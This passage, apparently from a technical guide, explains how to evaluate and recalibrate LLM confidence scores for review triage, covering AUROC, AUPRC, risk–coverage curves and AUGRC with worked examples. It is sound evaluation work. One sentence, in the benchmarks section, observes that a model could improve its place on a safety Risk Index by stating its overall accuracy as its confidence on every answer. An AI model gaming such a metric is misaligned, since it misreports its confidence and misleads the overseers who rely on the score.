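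Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It starts with one group of answers for each distinct confidence score. If a group has a higher share of correct answers than the next group up, the method merges the two and uses their combined share. It repeats this until the shares never fall as confidence rises.

The methods have very different effects on signal B:

| Mapping | 0.99 becomes | 0.95 becomes | ECE | Brier score |
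|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.292 | 0.271 |
| Temperature (T = 3.2) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.351 | 0.179 |
| Isotonic regression | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Isotonic regression makes B a perfect forecast. Platt scaling can come as close to this as one likes by using an ever steeper curve. A temperature can't do it, since it never moves a score across 0.5, and three answers above 0.5 are wrong. The best temperature makes the Brier score better and ECE worse, so the two measures disagree about whether it helped. (As before, scoring the mappings on the labels they learned from makes the results optimistic.)

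A mapping can't help A, because it can only turn A's single confidence value into another single value. Dey and colleagues divide refinement, the part of the Brier score that no mapping can lower, into noise in the outcomes and information missing from the confidence score. If the answers in their minutes-and-hours example had started with a confidence of 0.9, correcting it to 0.8 would lower the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. Only an additional input that identifies the conversion questions could remove the remaining 0.16.

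Their tests on four small LLMs show how much a single confidence score can leave out. They trained a predictor of correctness on the models' internal activations and the probabilities of all the answer choices, then compressed its predictions into an increasing function of the original confidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, this compression worsened the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that, for LLMs forecasting world events, classifiers trained on internal activations had a much lower ECE than the models' stated confidence.

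### Does recalibration change the review order?

Recalibrating with a strictly increasing mapping doesn't change the order of the answers, so reviewers with a fixed quota check the same answers as before. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested six LLMs as content moderators. The general-purpose models were all overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0, and fitting one temperature cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the ranking of the items. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) compares temperature scaling with beta calibration on eight pairs of model and data set. Each method had the lower ECE on four pairs, but the differences were negligible and the ranking was identical.

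Temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence when they have more than two options, because the new confidence then depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other options. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to its answer on one question and 0.40 to a single rival. On another question, it gives 0.64 to its answer and 0.09 to each of four rivals. A temperature of 2 lowers the first confidence to 0.55 and the second to 0.40, which reverses their ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) argues that such swaps are possible but rare. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a study of a system that assigns probabilities to typed answers, found that a single temperature moved AUROC for detecting errors only from 0.766 to 0.780.

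Isotonic regression creates ties wherever it merges groups. Suppose answers scored 0.7 and 0.8 have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, with ten answers at each score. Both scores become 0.7, so if the review quota covers only some of these twenty answers, the new scores can't determine which ones to check. A team can break the ties with the raw scores, but in the labelled data the answers with the higher raw score were less accurate.

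Isotonic regression is also easier to overfit because it is more flexible. In the Laya study, the researchers committed in advance to using whichever method had the lowest log loss on the fitting data. Isotonic regression had the lowest by a wide margin, at 0.446, but its log loss on new data was 0.774. The researchers had predicted that the chosen method would improve both log loss and ECE on new data. Isotonic regression did not improve both, although every temperature-based method did.

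A mapping may also stop working when the questions change. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines LLM judges, models that grade other models' answers, and finds that a mapping learned in one domain can worsen the Brier score in another. Many harmful mappings still passed a check on 1,024 examples from the new domain. To avoid needing labels from the new domain, Dey and colleagues fitted an isotonic mapping to a trained predictor's estimates of correctness there. This lowered the Brier score by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with an isotonic mapping from the old domain. When they moved to harder mathematics problems, the results varied by model and subject, and one model's result on prealgebra got worse.

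A small change in the mapping can greatly change how many answers a threshold rule accepts. In the mathematics test, one model's highest confidence fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516. With a threshold of 0.9, the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73.0% to zero.

### Training for calibration

Some methods try to improve calibration during training, and these can change the ranking much more. Fei Zhu and colleagues compared several of them on image classifiers in 2022 and found that many were useless or harmful for detecting errors. A method can reduce overconfidence by lowering confidence on correct answers, which makes them harder to tell from wrong ones.

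*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports a different result for a language model that trains repeatedly on its own output. One variant used the focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already predicts well. With an outdated temperature, its ECE was 0.147, against 0.090 for standard training. A new temperature, chosen without labels, lowered its ECE to 0.094, and its AUROC was then 0.750, against 0.699 for standard training. Rejecting the focal loss because of its first ECE would have meant giving up the better ranking over a calibration problem that changing one number, the temperature, could fix.

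The two results point in opposite directions, and the second comes from a single training setup. They are a good reason to recompute the ranking after any change to training and to recalibrate before comparing ECE.

### What LLM benchmarks report

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, evaluators prompt each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, then report accuracy and RMS calibration error. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which ranks models by accuracy on 2,500 questions, the first models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. By November 2026, nine of the leaderboard's ten most accurate entries had a calibration error listed, ranging from 20% to 57%. The other entry, the newly added Claude Sonnet 5.5, had an accuracy of 46.1% but no calibration figure.

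These figures are hard to compare across models because they depend heavily on accuracy. A model that always states 95% confidence has a calibration error of 90 points if it gets 5% of the questions right, but 50 points if it gets 45% right. RMS calibration error is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its RMS calibration error.

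| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) | Ceiling on average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a much lower calibration error than Nova Pro, but the upper limit on its average confidence is higher. Its lower error could therefore come entirely from answering more questions correctly. Comparing models with equal accuracy is more informative. The entry just above Gemini on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of only 20%, so its average confidence can't be above about 67%.

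*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that calibration error should not be used to measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right and always states 0% confidence has an error of 100%. Neither model's confidence would help anyone choose which answers to check.

Mistakes in the answer key also affect calibration error, because a correct answer given with high confidence then counts as a confident error. *HLE-Verified* (2026) therefore compares accuracy and calibration error before and after revising faulty questions. It tests eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with five runs per question.

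The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which created the benchmark with Scale AI, also uses miscalibration on it in a Risk Index of frontier models (CAIS, *AI Safety Newsletter #66*). The index averages scores from six tests, and lower means safer. A model could therefore improve its position by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

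## What does AUROC measure, and what does it leave out?

AUROC measures only the order of the confidence scores, which is all that matters under a review quota. Calibration error ignores that order. *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026), a study of legal classification, notes that most research on detecting correct LLM answers reports AUROC, and gives two reasons for using it: it needs no threshold, and it remains usable when correct answers far outnumber wrong ones.

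### Counting pairs

Sarfati and colleagues describe AUROC as a bet that, when you draw one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with a tie counting as half a win.

The ten answers from the earlier example include seven correct and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. Under signal A every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 10.5/21 = 0.5, the same as for random scores. Signal B gives every correct answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, so it wins all 21 pairs and its AUROC is 1. Signal C wins some pairs, ties others and loses two:

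| Score of the correct answer | Score of the wrong answer | Pairs | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |

Its AUROC is 14.5/21, or 0.69.

### The area under the curve

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In triage, reviewers check answers in order, starting with the least confident. The curve's vertical axis shows the share of all wrong answers they have reached so far. The horizontal axis shows the share of all correct answers they have reached, and so reviewed unnecessarily.

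Signal C's curve starts at (0, 0). After the four answers at 0.5, reviewers have seen two of the seven correct answers and two of the three wrong ones, so the curve is at (2/7, 2/3). After all ten answers, it is at (1, 1). Straight lines join these points because reviewers take answers with the same score in random order. The area is 2/21 under the first line and 25/42 under the second, which add up to 29/42, or 0.69 again.

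The two calculations agree because each correct answer moves the curve right by the same amount, here 1/7. The curve's height at that step is the share of wrong answers with lower confidence than that correct answer. The area is the average of these heights, so it equals the share of all pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. When a correct and a wrong answer tie, the curve slopes, and the area under it counts the pair as half.

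Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. In their example, one reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Comparing each of the 51 abnormal cases with each of the 58 normal ones gave 0.893, exactly the area under the ROC curve when its points are joined by straight lines. The equivalence doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. Hanley and McNeil also fitted a smooth curve that assumed normal distributions, which gave an area of 0.911. They attributed the difference to the coarse five-point scale, a problem that also affects LLMs whose stated confidence takes only a few values.

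### Why AUROC can't detect overconfidence

AUROC depends only on which score in each pair is higher, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged. If signal C gave 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.8 and 0.5, its AUROC would still be 0.69, but its average confidence would rise from 0.68 to 0.986, although only 70% of the answers are correct.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often choose more extensive surgery when the estimate is at least 10%. On 894 patients, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but every patient would then fall below the 10% threshold. The paper calls AUROC semi-proper because the true probabilities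 have the best expected AUROC, but so do many wrong ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether the confidence scores themselves are meaningful. This is a serious objection if a team uses a threshold, but not if it uses a quota.

AUROC falls below 0.5 when a model tends to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones, so it can detect a reversed order. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, asked 20 LLMs whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. The two replies together gave four levels of confidence. On 524 items, 18 of the models had an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.72, but DeepSeek-R1's was 0.031. DeepSeek-R1 kept 18% of its answers, and only 25% of those were correct, compared with 99% of the answers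 it withdrew.

Reversing DeepSeek-R1's scores would raise its AUROC to 0.969, but on one type of task its AUROC was 0.504, so ranking answers by its scores in either order would have done about as well as chance there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall AUROC, 0.717, but its AUROC ranged from 0.485 to 0.965 across six types of task, so a team that handles only one type can't rely on the overall value.

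### Equal AUROC, different reviews

Two simpler measures show how well a particular review quota works. Recall at K is the share of all errors that are among the K least confident answers. Precision at K is the share of those K answers that are wrong. If reviewers check three of the ten answers, both measures are 1 for signal B, 0.5 for C and 0.3 for A. They are equal here only because the number of reviews matches the number of errors.

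AUROC doesn't determine either measure. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and two signals rank them for review. Ranking X puts five errors first, then 36 correct answers, then the other five errors. Ranking Y puts 18 correct answers first, then all ten errors.

There are 900 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Under X, the first five errors come before all 90 correct answers and the other five come before 54 of them, which makes 450 + 270 = 720 wins. Under Y, each of the ten errors comes before 72 correct answers, which also makes 720. Both rankings have an AUROC of 0.8, but reviewers would find very different numbers of errors:

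| Answers reviewed | Errors found with X | Errors found with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 23 | 5 | 5 |
| 28 | 5 | 10 |
| 46 | 10 | 10 |

A team with time for ten reviews should choose X, and a team with time for 28 should choose Y.

What the two rankings share is the average position of an error in the queue, which is 23.5 for both. For N answers with W errors, that average is

(W + 1)/2 + (1 − AUROC) × (N − W).

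AUROC therefore fixes how far down the queue the errors are on average, but not how they are spread around that average.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove a closely related result. If e is the error rate, recall averaged over all possible quotas, from no answers to all of them, is

e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC.

For X and Y this is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77. The average gives equal weight to quotas of 5% and 80%, although a team that can review only one answer in twenty has no use for the second. (AUROC is also an average over review costs, and the statistician David Hand criticised it because the weights differ from one signal to another.)

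Their experiments include a real case of this kind. Three small LLMs solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions. One confidence score was the probability of a "yes" verdict, much like P(True), and the other came from a classifier trained on the model's internal activations during the judgement. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the verdict score had an AUROC of 0.873 and the classifier 0.858, a difference that could be due to chance. But reviewing the 66 answers with the lowest confidence, 5% of the total, caught about 33 of the 107 errors (31%) with the verdict score and 43 (40%) with the classifier. When 20% of the answers were reviewed, the researchers found no clear difference between the two.

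The gap at the top of the queue is often much smaller. *B-CARE* (2026) compares two ways of ranking likely errors when LLMs label the stance of a text, for example for or against a policy. Averaged over twelve combinations of data set and model, their AUROCs were 0.760 and 0.761. At a quota of 10%, they found 26.1% and 25.6% of the errors. Rankings with equal AUROCs can still differ greatly at the top of the queue, but detecting this requires comparing them at the quota you plan to use.

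### What the error rate changes

AUROC compares one correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. If errors become more common but the score distributions for correct and wrong answers stay the same, AUROC doesn't change, although precision and recall at a quota do.

Suppose the scores of correct answers and of wrong answers both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are d apart. The difference between a random correct score and a random wrong one is then normal with mean d and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a d of 1.81. If people review the lowest-scoring 5% of answers, the results are as follows:

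| Share of all answers that are wrong | Errors found | Reviewed answers that are wrong | Most errors any ranking could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 11% | 100% |
| 10% | 36% | 73% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% | 96% | 17% |

The signal separates correct answers from errors equally well in all three rows. When errors are rare, reviewers catch more than half of them but spend most of their time on correct answers. Reviewers find an error in nearly every answer they check when errors are common, but most errors go unreviewed because there are six times as many errors as reviews.

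If reviewers check K answers, every possible split between errors and correct answers lies on a sloping line on the ROC graph, and reviewers stop where the curve crosses that line. Changing the error rate moves the line but doesn't change the curve or the area under it.

Two of the verdict scores in Gulati and Wunder's tests have the same AUROC, 0.848. One is for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, where 6% of the answers were wrong, and the other is for Qwen2.5 7B on the harder MATH data set, where 27% were wrong. Using the scores to pick 5% of answers for review caught 26% of Gemma's errors and 16% of Qwen's. About 32% of Gemma's reviewed answers were wrong, compared with about 85% of Qwen's.

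When the error rate is high, two scores with very different AUROCs can also find similar shares of the errors at a small quota. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.865 and the verdict score 0.696, the widest gap in the study. At a quota of 5%, however, the classifier found 10.1% of the errors and the verdict score 8.0%. Because 49% of the answers were wrong, no ranking could have found more than about 10.1% at that quota. Reporting precision and recall alongside their highest possible values would make such cases visible.

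The share of errors in the test set must also match the share in real use. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports precision and recall for reviews of the riskiest 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The 3,000 labelled translations deliberately overrepresent high-risk ones, so the study warns against applying their raw error percentages to the full set of 46,479. Precision at a quota, if calculated directly from this sample, would not carry over to the full set either.

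### Partial AUROC and the precision–recall curve

Partial AUROC is one of two common summaries that emphasise the top of the queue. It uses only part of the ROC curve, such as the part where reviewers have seen at most 10% of the correct answers. Throughout that range, reviewers using ranking X have found half of the errors and those using ranking Y have found none, so X scores higher.

A limit on the share of correct answers that get reviewed doesn't fix the total number of reviews. When reviewers have seen 10% of the correct answers, they have done 14 reviews under X but 9 under Y. Van Calster and colleagues object more generally that such limits have no basis in decision theory, because the threshold they imply depends on the error rate and on the rest of the curve.

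The other option is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall as the review continues. Researchers usually estimate the area by average precision, which is calculated by finding the share of answers reviewed so far that are wrong each time the review reaches an error, then averaging these shares over all the errors. Ranking X has an average precision of 0.59 and Y only 0.22. Going by these scores, both the ten-review team and the 28-review team would choose X, although Y finds twice as many errors as X in 28 reviews.

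AUPRC depends on the error rate. As *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) explains, random scores have an AUPRC equal to the error rate, whereas their AUROC is always 0.5. That study, which looks for mistakes in how LLMs call software tools, divides AUPRC by the error rate to compare models. The ratio shows how much better a signal is than chance, but its maximum still varies with each model's error rate. It is 2 if half of the answers are wrong and 100 if 1% are.

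Unlike AUROC, AUPRC also depends on whether errors or correct answers count as hits. Signals A and C have average precisions of 0.3 and 0.43 for finding errors, but 0.7 and about 0.80 for finding correct answers. An evaluator therefore has to state which of the two a figure counts as hits.

### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers consider AUPRC the better measure when one class is rare. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) gives the usual reason. If nearly all cases are negative (here, correct answers), even many false alarms are a small share of them, so the ROC curve barely moves. In the table's row with 1% errors, for example, reviewers see only 4.5% of the correct answers, but those make up 89% of the answers they review. *VAE-Inf* (2026) also calls AUROC potentially misleading when classes are very unequal, citing a 2015 paper by Takaya Saito and Marc Rehmsmeier.

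In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the general claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC when classes are imbalanced. They show that the two measures differ mainly in how they weight ranking mistakes. If a review queue is meant to put wrong answers first, a correct answer just ahead of a wrong one is a mistake. Swapping the two improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the queue, but improves AUPRC more near the top.

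With 100 answers and ten errors, each such swap adds 1/900, or about 0.001, to AUROC. Moving the first error from second place to first adds 0.05 to average precision, while moving the sixth error of ranking X from 42nd place to 41st adds only 0.0003. Average precision gives more weight to swaps near the top whether or not errors are rare, so McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on how people will use the ranking. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when the use is unknown or when missing a case is the main danger.

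They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim about rare classes. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. Van Calster and colleagues also see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, since it is meant to measure separation, not the consequences of false alarms.

Critics of AUROC do raise a valid concern about workload in triage. When the quota is small, only the top of the queue affects what reviewers see, much as in the molecule case. In Gulati and Wunder's test of Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, where AUROC didn't separate the two signals, average precision was 0.538 for the classifier and 0.419 for the verdict score, which agreed with the result at a quota of 5%. But the two verdict scores with the same AUROC of 0.848 had average precisions of 0.295 and 0.690, largely because one model made many more errors. AUPRC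 is useful for comparing signals on the same answers, but a team that knows its quota can measure recall at that quota directly.

In a queue with several sources, choosing a signal by AUPRC could also help reviewers find errors from an unreliable source while neglecting the rare errors of a better one. This concern comes from a simulation by McDermott and colleagues, who ranked two groups with 5% and 1% positive cases and repeatedly chose the changes that most improved either AUPRC or AUROC. Choosing by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives and, in the more realistic version, made the ranking within the other group worse. Choosing by AUROC improved results for both groups. On four real data sets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar rates of positive cases, with a mild effect in the same direction when the rates differed more.

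### What happens when sources share a queue

AUROC can also change when answers from different models or tasks go into one queue. Suppose two models each give seven correct answers and three wrong ones. The first model's answers have signal B's scores, 0.99 when correct and 0.95 when wrong. The second model's confidence is 0.9 when correct and 0.4 when wrong. Each signal has an AUROC of 1 on its own model's answers.

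Together, the two models give 14 correct and 6 wrong answers, which form 84 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The second model's seven correct answers have a confidence of 0.9, lower than the 0.95 of the first model's three errors. These 21 pairs are ranked in the wrong order, so the pooled AUROC is 63/84 = 0.75. If reviewers checked the six answers with the lowest confidence, they would see the second model's three errors and three of its correct answers, but miss all of the first model's errors.

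Recalibrating each model separately would solve this. If recalibration moved the scores of both models' correct answers to 1 and those of their wrong answers to 0, the pooled AUROC would be 1. A single increasing transformation of all 20 scores could not do the same, because it would keep 0.95 above 0.9. Recalibration can therefore change the review order when each source gets its own mapping, even if every mapping is strictly increasing.

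The loss grows with the number of sources. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs scores that rank cases perfectly within each source but place all of one source's cases above or below all of another's. If the sources are the same size and have the same error rate, the pooled AUROC is 1/2 + 1/(2G) for G sources. That is 0.75 for two sources, as in the example, and 0.55 for ten.

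They also compared 35 confidence methods, or 595 pairs, on 11,019 answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B to four question-answering and mathematics tasks. In the half of the data they kept for confirmation, one method beat the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs. In 66 of these, the losing method could still have the higher pooled AUROC if the tasks appeared in different proportions. For example, the probability of the whole answer beat a measure of agreement between sampled answers on every task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.080 higher when the four tasks had equal shares, but 0.079 lower with another mix.

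These reversals depended partly on the grading. One task counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. The researchers found 62 reversals in one half of the data, among the comparisons with a winner on every task, and chose a task mix that produced each one. Only 13 of the 62 also appeared in the confirmation half under all three definitions of correctness they tried.

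Replacing the raw scores with ranks within each task removed all 66 reversals, but it also removes information about which task has more errors. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and scores every answer 0.9, while another is right half the time and scores every answer 0.5. AUROC is 0.5 within each source, but with 100 answers from each, the pooled AUROC is 0.74 because the less reliable source has lower scores, so reviewers would check its answers first. Ranking within each source would tie all 200 answers and reduce the pooled AUROC to 0.5. Mapping each source's scores to probabilities would keep the difference between the sources, because 0.9 and 0.5 already match their accuracy.

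How to calculate AUROC for answers from several sources depends on how reviewers work. If all the answers go into one queue, the pooled AUROC should use the same mix of sources as the real queue. If each source has its own reviewers, nobody compares answers from different sources, and Movahhedrad and colleagues consider an average of each source's AUROC more appropriate.

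## How do risk–coverage curves show what is left after review?

A risk–coverage curve describes the answers that are accepted without review and sent to users. It plots selective risk, the error rate among those answers, against coverage, their share of all answers. AUROC and recall instead measure how well a review order finds errors.

To draw the curve, sort the answers from most to least confident. Accept the first answer and note whether it is wrong, then accept the first two and work out their error rate, and continue until you have accepted them all. The curve plots the error rate at each step against coverage, so it always ends at the model's overall error rate. Near its end, the ten answers from the earlier example give these values, averaged over the possible orders of tied answers:

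| Answers accepted | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If reviewers have time to check three answers, the other seven go to users. None of those seven is wrong under signal B, while the expected error rate among them is 21% under C and 30% under A.

Researchers call letting a machine decline uncertain cases selective classification or selective prediction. C. K. Chow analysed the idea for character recognition in 1957. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied the trade-off between risk and coverage in 2010, and Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective classification to deep neural networks in 2017.

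### Reading the curve at one point

Someone who runs a review queue usually needs only one point on the curve. If reviewers can check 20% of the answers, coverage is 0.8, and the curve shows the error rate among the answers that go out unchecked. In Wang's FinQA test, the trained classifier left about 166 errors in every 800 accepted answers from Qwen3-8B, a selective risk of 21%. The selective risk for Llama-3.1-8B was 31%. A manager can see from these rates how often users will get a wrong answer, which an AUROC can't show. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of when models should abstain from answering scientific questions, reports the error rate at coverages of 0.8 and 0.9 for this reason.

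You can also fix the error rate and read off the coverage, which shows how much work the model can take over from people. If at most 5% of the accepted answers may be wrong, seven of the ten answers can pass without review with signal B. None can pass with signals A and C, because even C's most confident group has an error rate of 17%.

The same 5% error rate among accepted answers can leave different numbers of undetected errors, depending on coverage. With 80% coverage, 40 of every thousand answers are both wrong and accepted. With 20% coverage there are only 10, but reviewers have to check 800 answers rather than 200.

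Many LLM scores give a team only a few points to choose from on the risk–coverage curve. A threshold accepts or rejects all answers with the same score together, so a score with six values offers only six thresholds. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* counts the usable values in 25 combinations of model and data set. When the models stated their confidence as a number, each combination had between 1 and 13 values, with a median of 6, and typically 58% of the answers shared the most common one. Often, no threshold would have accepted just the most confident 70% of answers. Asking for confidence to three decimal places only added noise, and the scores separated the classes less well in all six combinations tested.

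Coverage can depend on which thresholds are available, even when the scores have many values. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities were mostly above 0.99, but thresholds could move only in steps of about 0.005. The highest coverage with an error rate of at most 5% was between 0% and 5%. Temperature scaling spread the scores out and raised that coverage to between 63% and 75%. The scaling didn't change the order of the scores, so a team that could set exact thresholds would have gained nothing from it.

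### Areas under the curve

Researchers who compare confidence methods often don't know which coverage people will use, so they summarise the whole curve. The most common summary is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which Geifman, Guy Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced in 2018. A lower AURC is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual calculation, which averages the selective risk after accepting one answer, two answers and so on.

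Excess AURC is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers. The accuracy–rejection curve plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share rejected, so the area under it is 1 − AURC. Papers differ in whether a higher or lower area is better and in the range of coverage they include. Cacioli, for example, reports the area under the accuracy curve for coverages from 0.1 to 1, where higher is better.

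The prediction rejection ratio is the share of the gap between a random and a perfect ranking that a signal closes, so a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a similar rescaling of AURC, which Vazhentsev and colleagues proposed because raw values depend on the data set and the model. The last column below shows the ratio calculated from AURC.

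| Signal | AURC | Excess AURC | Accuracy–rejection area | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.235 | 0.700 | 0 |
| B | 0.065 | 0 | 0.935 | 1 |
| C | 0.204 | 0.139 | 0.796 | 0.41 |

All four columns rank the signals B, C, A, as AUROC does, and like AUROC they ignore calibration.

Excess AURC still depends on the model's accuracy, although it was meant to remove that effect. On a large data set, a random ranking has an excess AURC of about 0.25 if 30% of the answers are wrong and 0.09 if 10% are, so the second ranking looks much better even though both are useless.

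### How one confident error can dominate AURC

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to AURC because it averages selective risk over all coverages. This gives the error rate on the single most confident answer as much weight as the error rate on all the answers. They accept selective risk as a measure at one chosen coverage, where a patient can use it to judge how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong.

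In an example where two systems each give twenty answers, System D gets sixteen right. Its errors are its most confident answer and its three least confident ones. System E gets fifteen right, and its errors are its tenth to fourteenth most confident answers.

| Measure | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Errors left after five reviews | 1 | 5 |
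| AURC (lower is better) | 0.195 | 0.146 |

System D is more accurate than E, ranks its answers better and leaves fewer errors after five reviews, but E has the better AURC. D's most confident answer is wrong, so its selective risk is 100% at the first step, 50% at the second and 33% at the third. That error contributes 0.180 of D's AURC of 0.195. E would leave fewer errors than D only if reviewers checked at least eleven of the twenty answers.

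*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight that AURC gives to each error. A wrong answer with higher confidence than a share G of all answers has a weight of −ln(1 − G). This is the logarithmic penalty from earlier, with the answer's rank in place of its confidence. The weight is 0.69 for an error with higher confidence than half the answers, and 6.91, about ten times as much, for one with higher confidence than 99.9% of them.

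Luo and colleagues consider this weighting sensible because a highly confident error is accepted at almost any threshold, while a less confident one is rejected at lower thresholds. They train LLMs with rewards that use the same weights. Their argument is reasonable if the model will answer only the few questions it is surest about. But a linear weight would also reflect how much of the coverage range an error is accepted over. An error ranked at the very top by confidence is accepted over the whole range, which is only twice as much as for an error ranked in the middle.

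### Counting undetected errors among all answers

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. If eight of ten answers are accepted and one of those eight is wrong, selective risk is 1/8 and generalized risk is 1/10. Generalized risk never falls as coverage rises, because accepting another answer can't remove an error already accepted.

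The area under this curve, AUGRC, is the share of answers that are wrong and unreviewed, averaged over all possible coverages. Each error now has a weight of G rather than −ln(1 − G), so moving an error one place has the same effect anywhere in the ranking.

AUGRC follows from accuracy (acc) and AUROC alone. Averaging over all coverages is the same as picking a random answer as the cut-off and accepting every answer with higher confidence. AUGRC is therefore the probability that a second random answer is wrong and has higher confidence than the cut-off answer. This can happen in two ways:

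- Both answers are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − acc)². The second has the higher confidence half the time, which gives ½(1 − acc)².
- The cut-off answer is correct and the second is wrong, which has a probability of acc × (1 − acc). The wrong answer has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

Ties count half, as they do in AUROC. With an accuracy of 0.7, the second term is 0.045 for each of the three signals, so they differ only in the first term.

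| Signal | AUROC | First term | Second term | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Signal B's value means that, on average over all coverages, 45 of every thousand answers are undetected errors. No ranking of these answers can do better, because any coverage above 0.7 must include some errors. System D has a lower, and therefore better, AUGRC than system E (0.060 versus 0.106), and it is also better on accuracy and AUROC. The formula guarantees this agreement, because AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

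The formula also implies that AUGRC ranks signals in exactly the same order as AUROC when they score the same answers, because accuracy is then fixed. Calculating the prediction rejection ratio from generalized risk gives 2 × AUROC − 1 (0.38 for signal C), which is AUROC on another scale.

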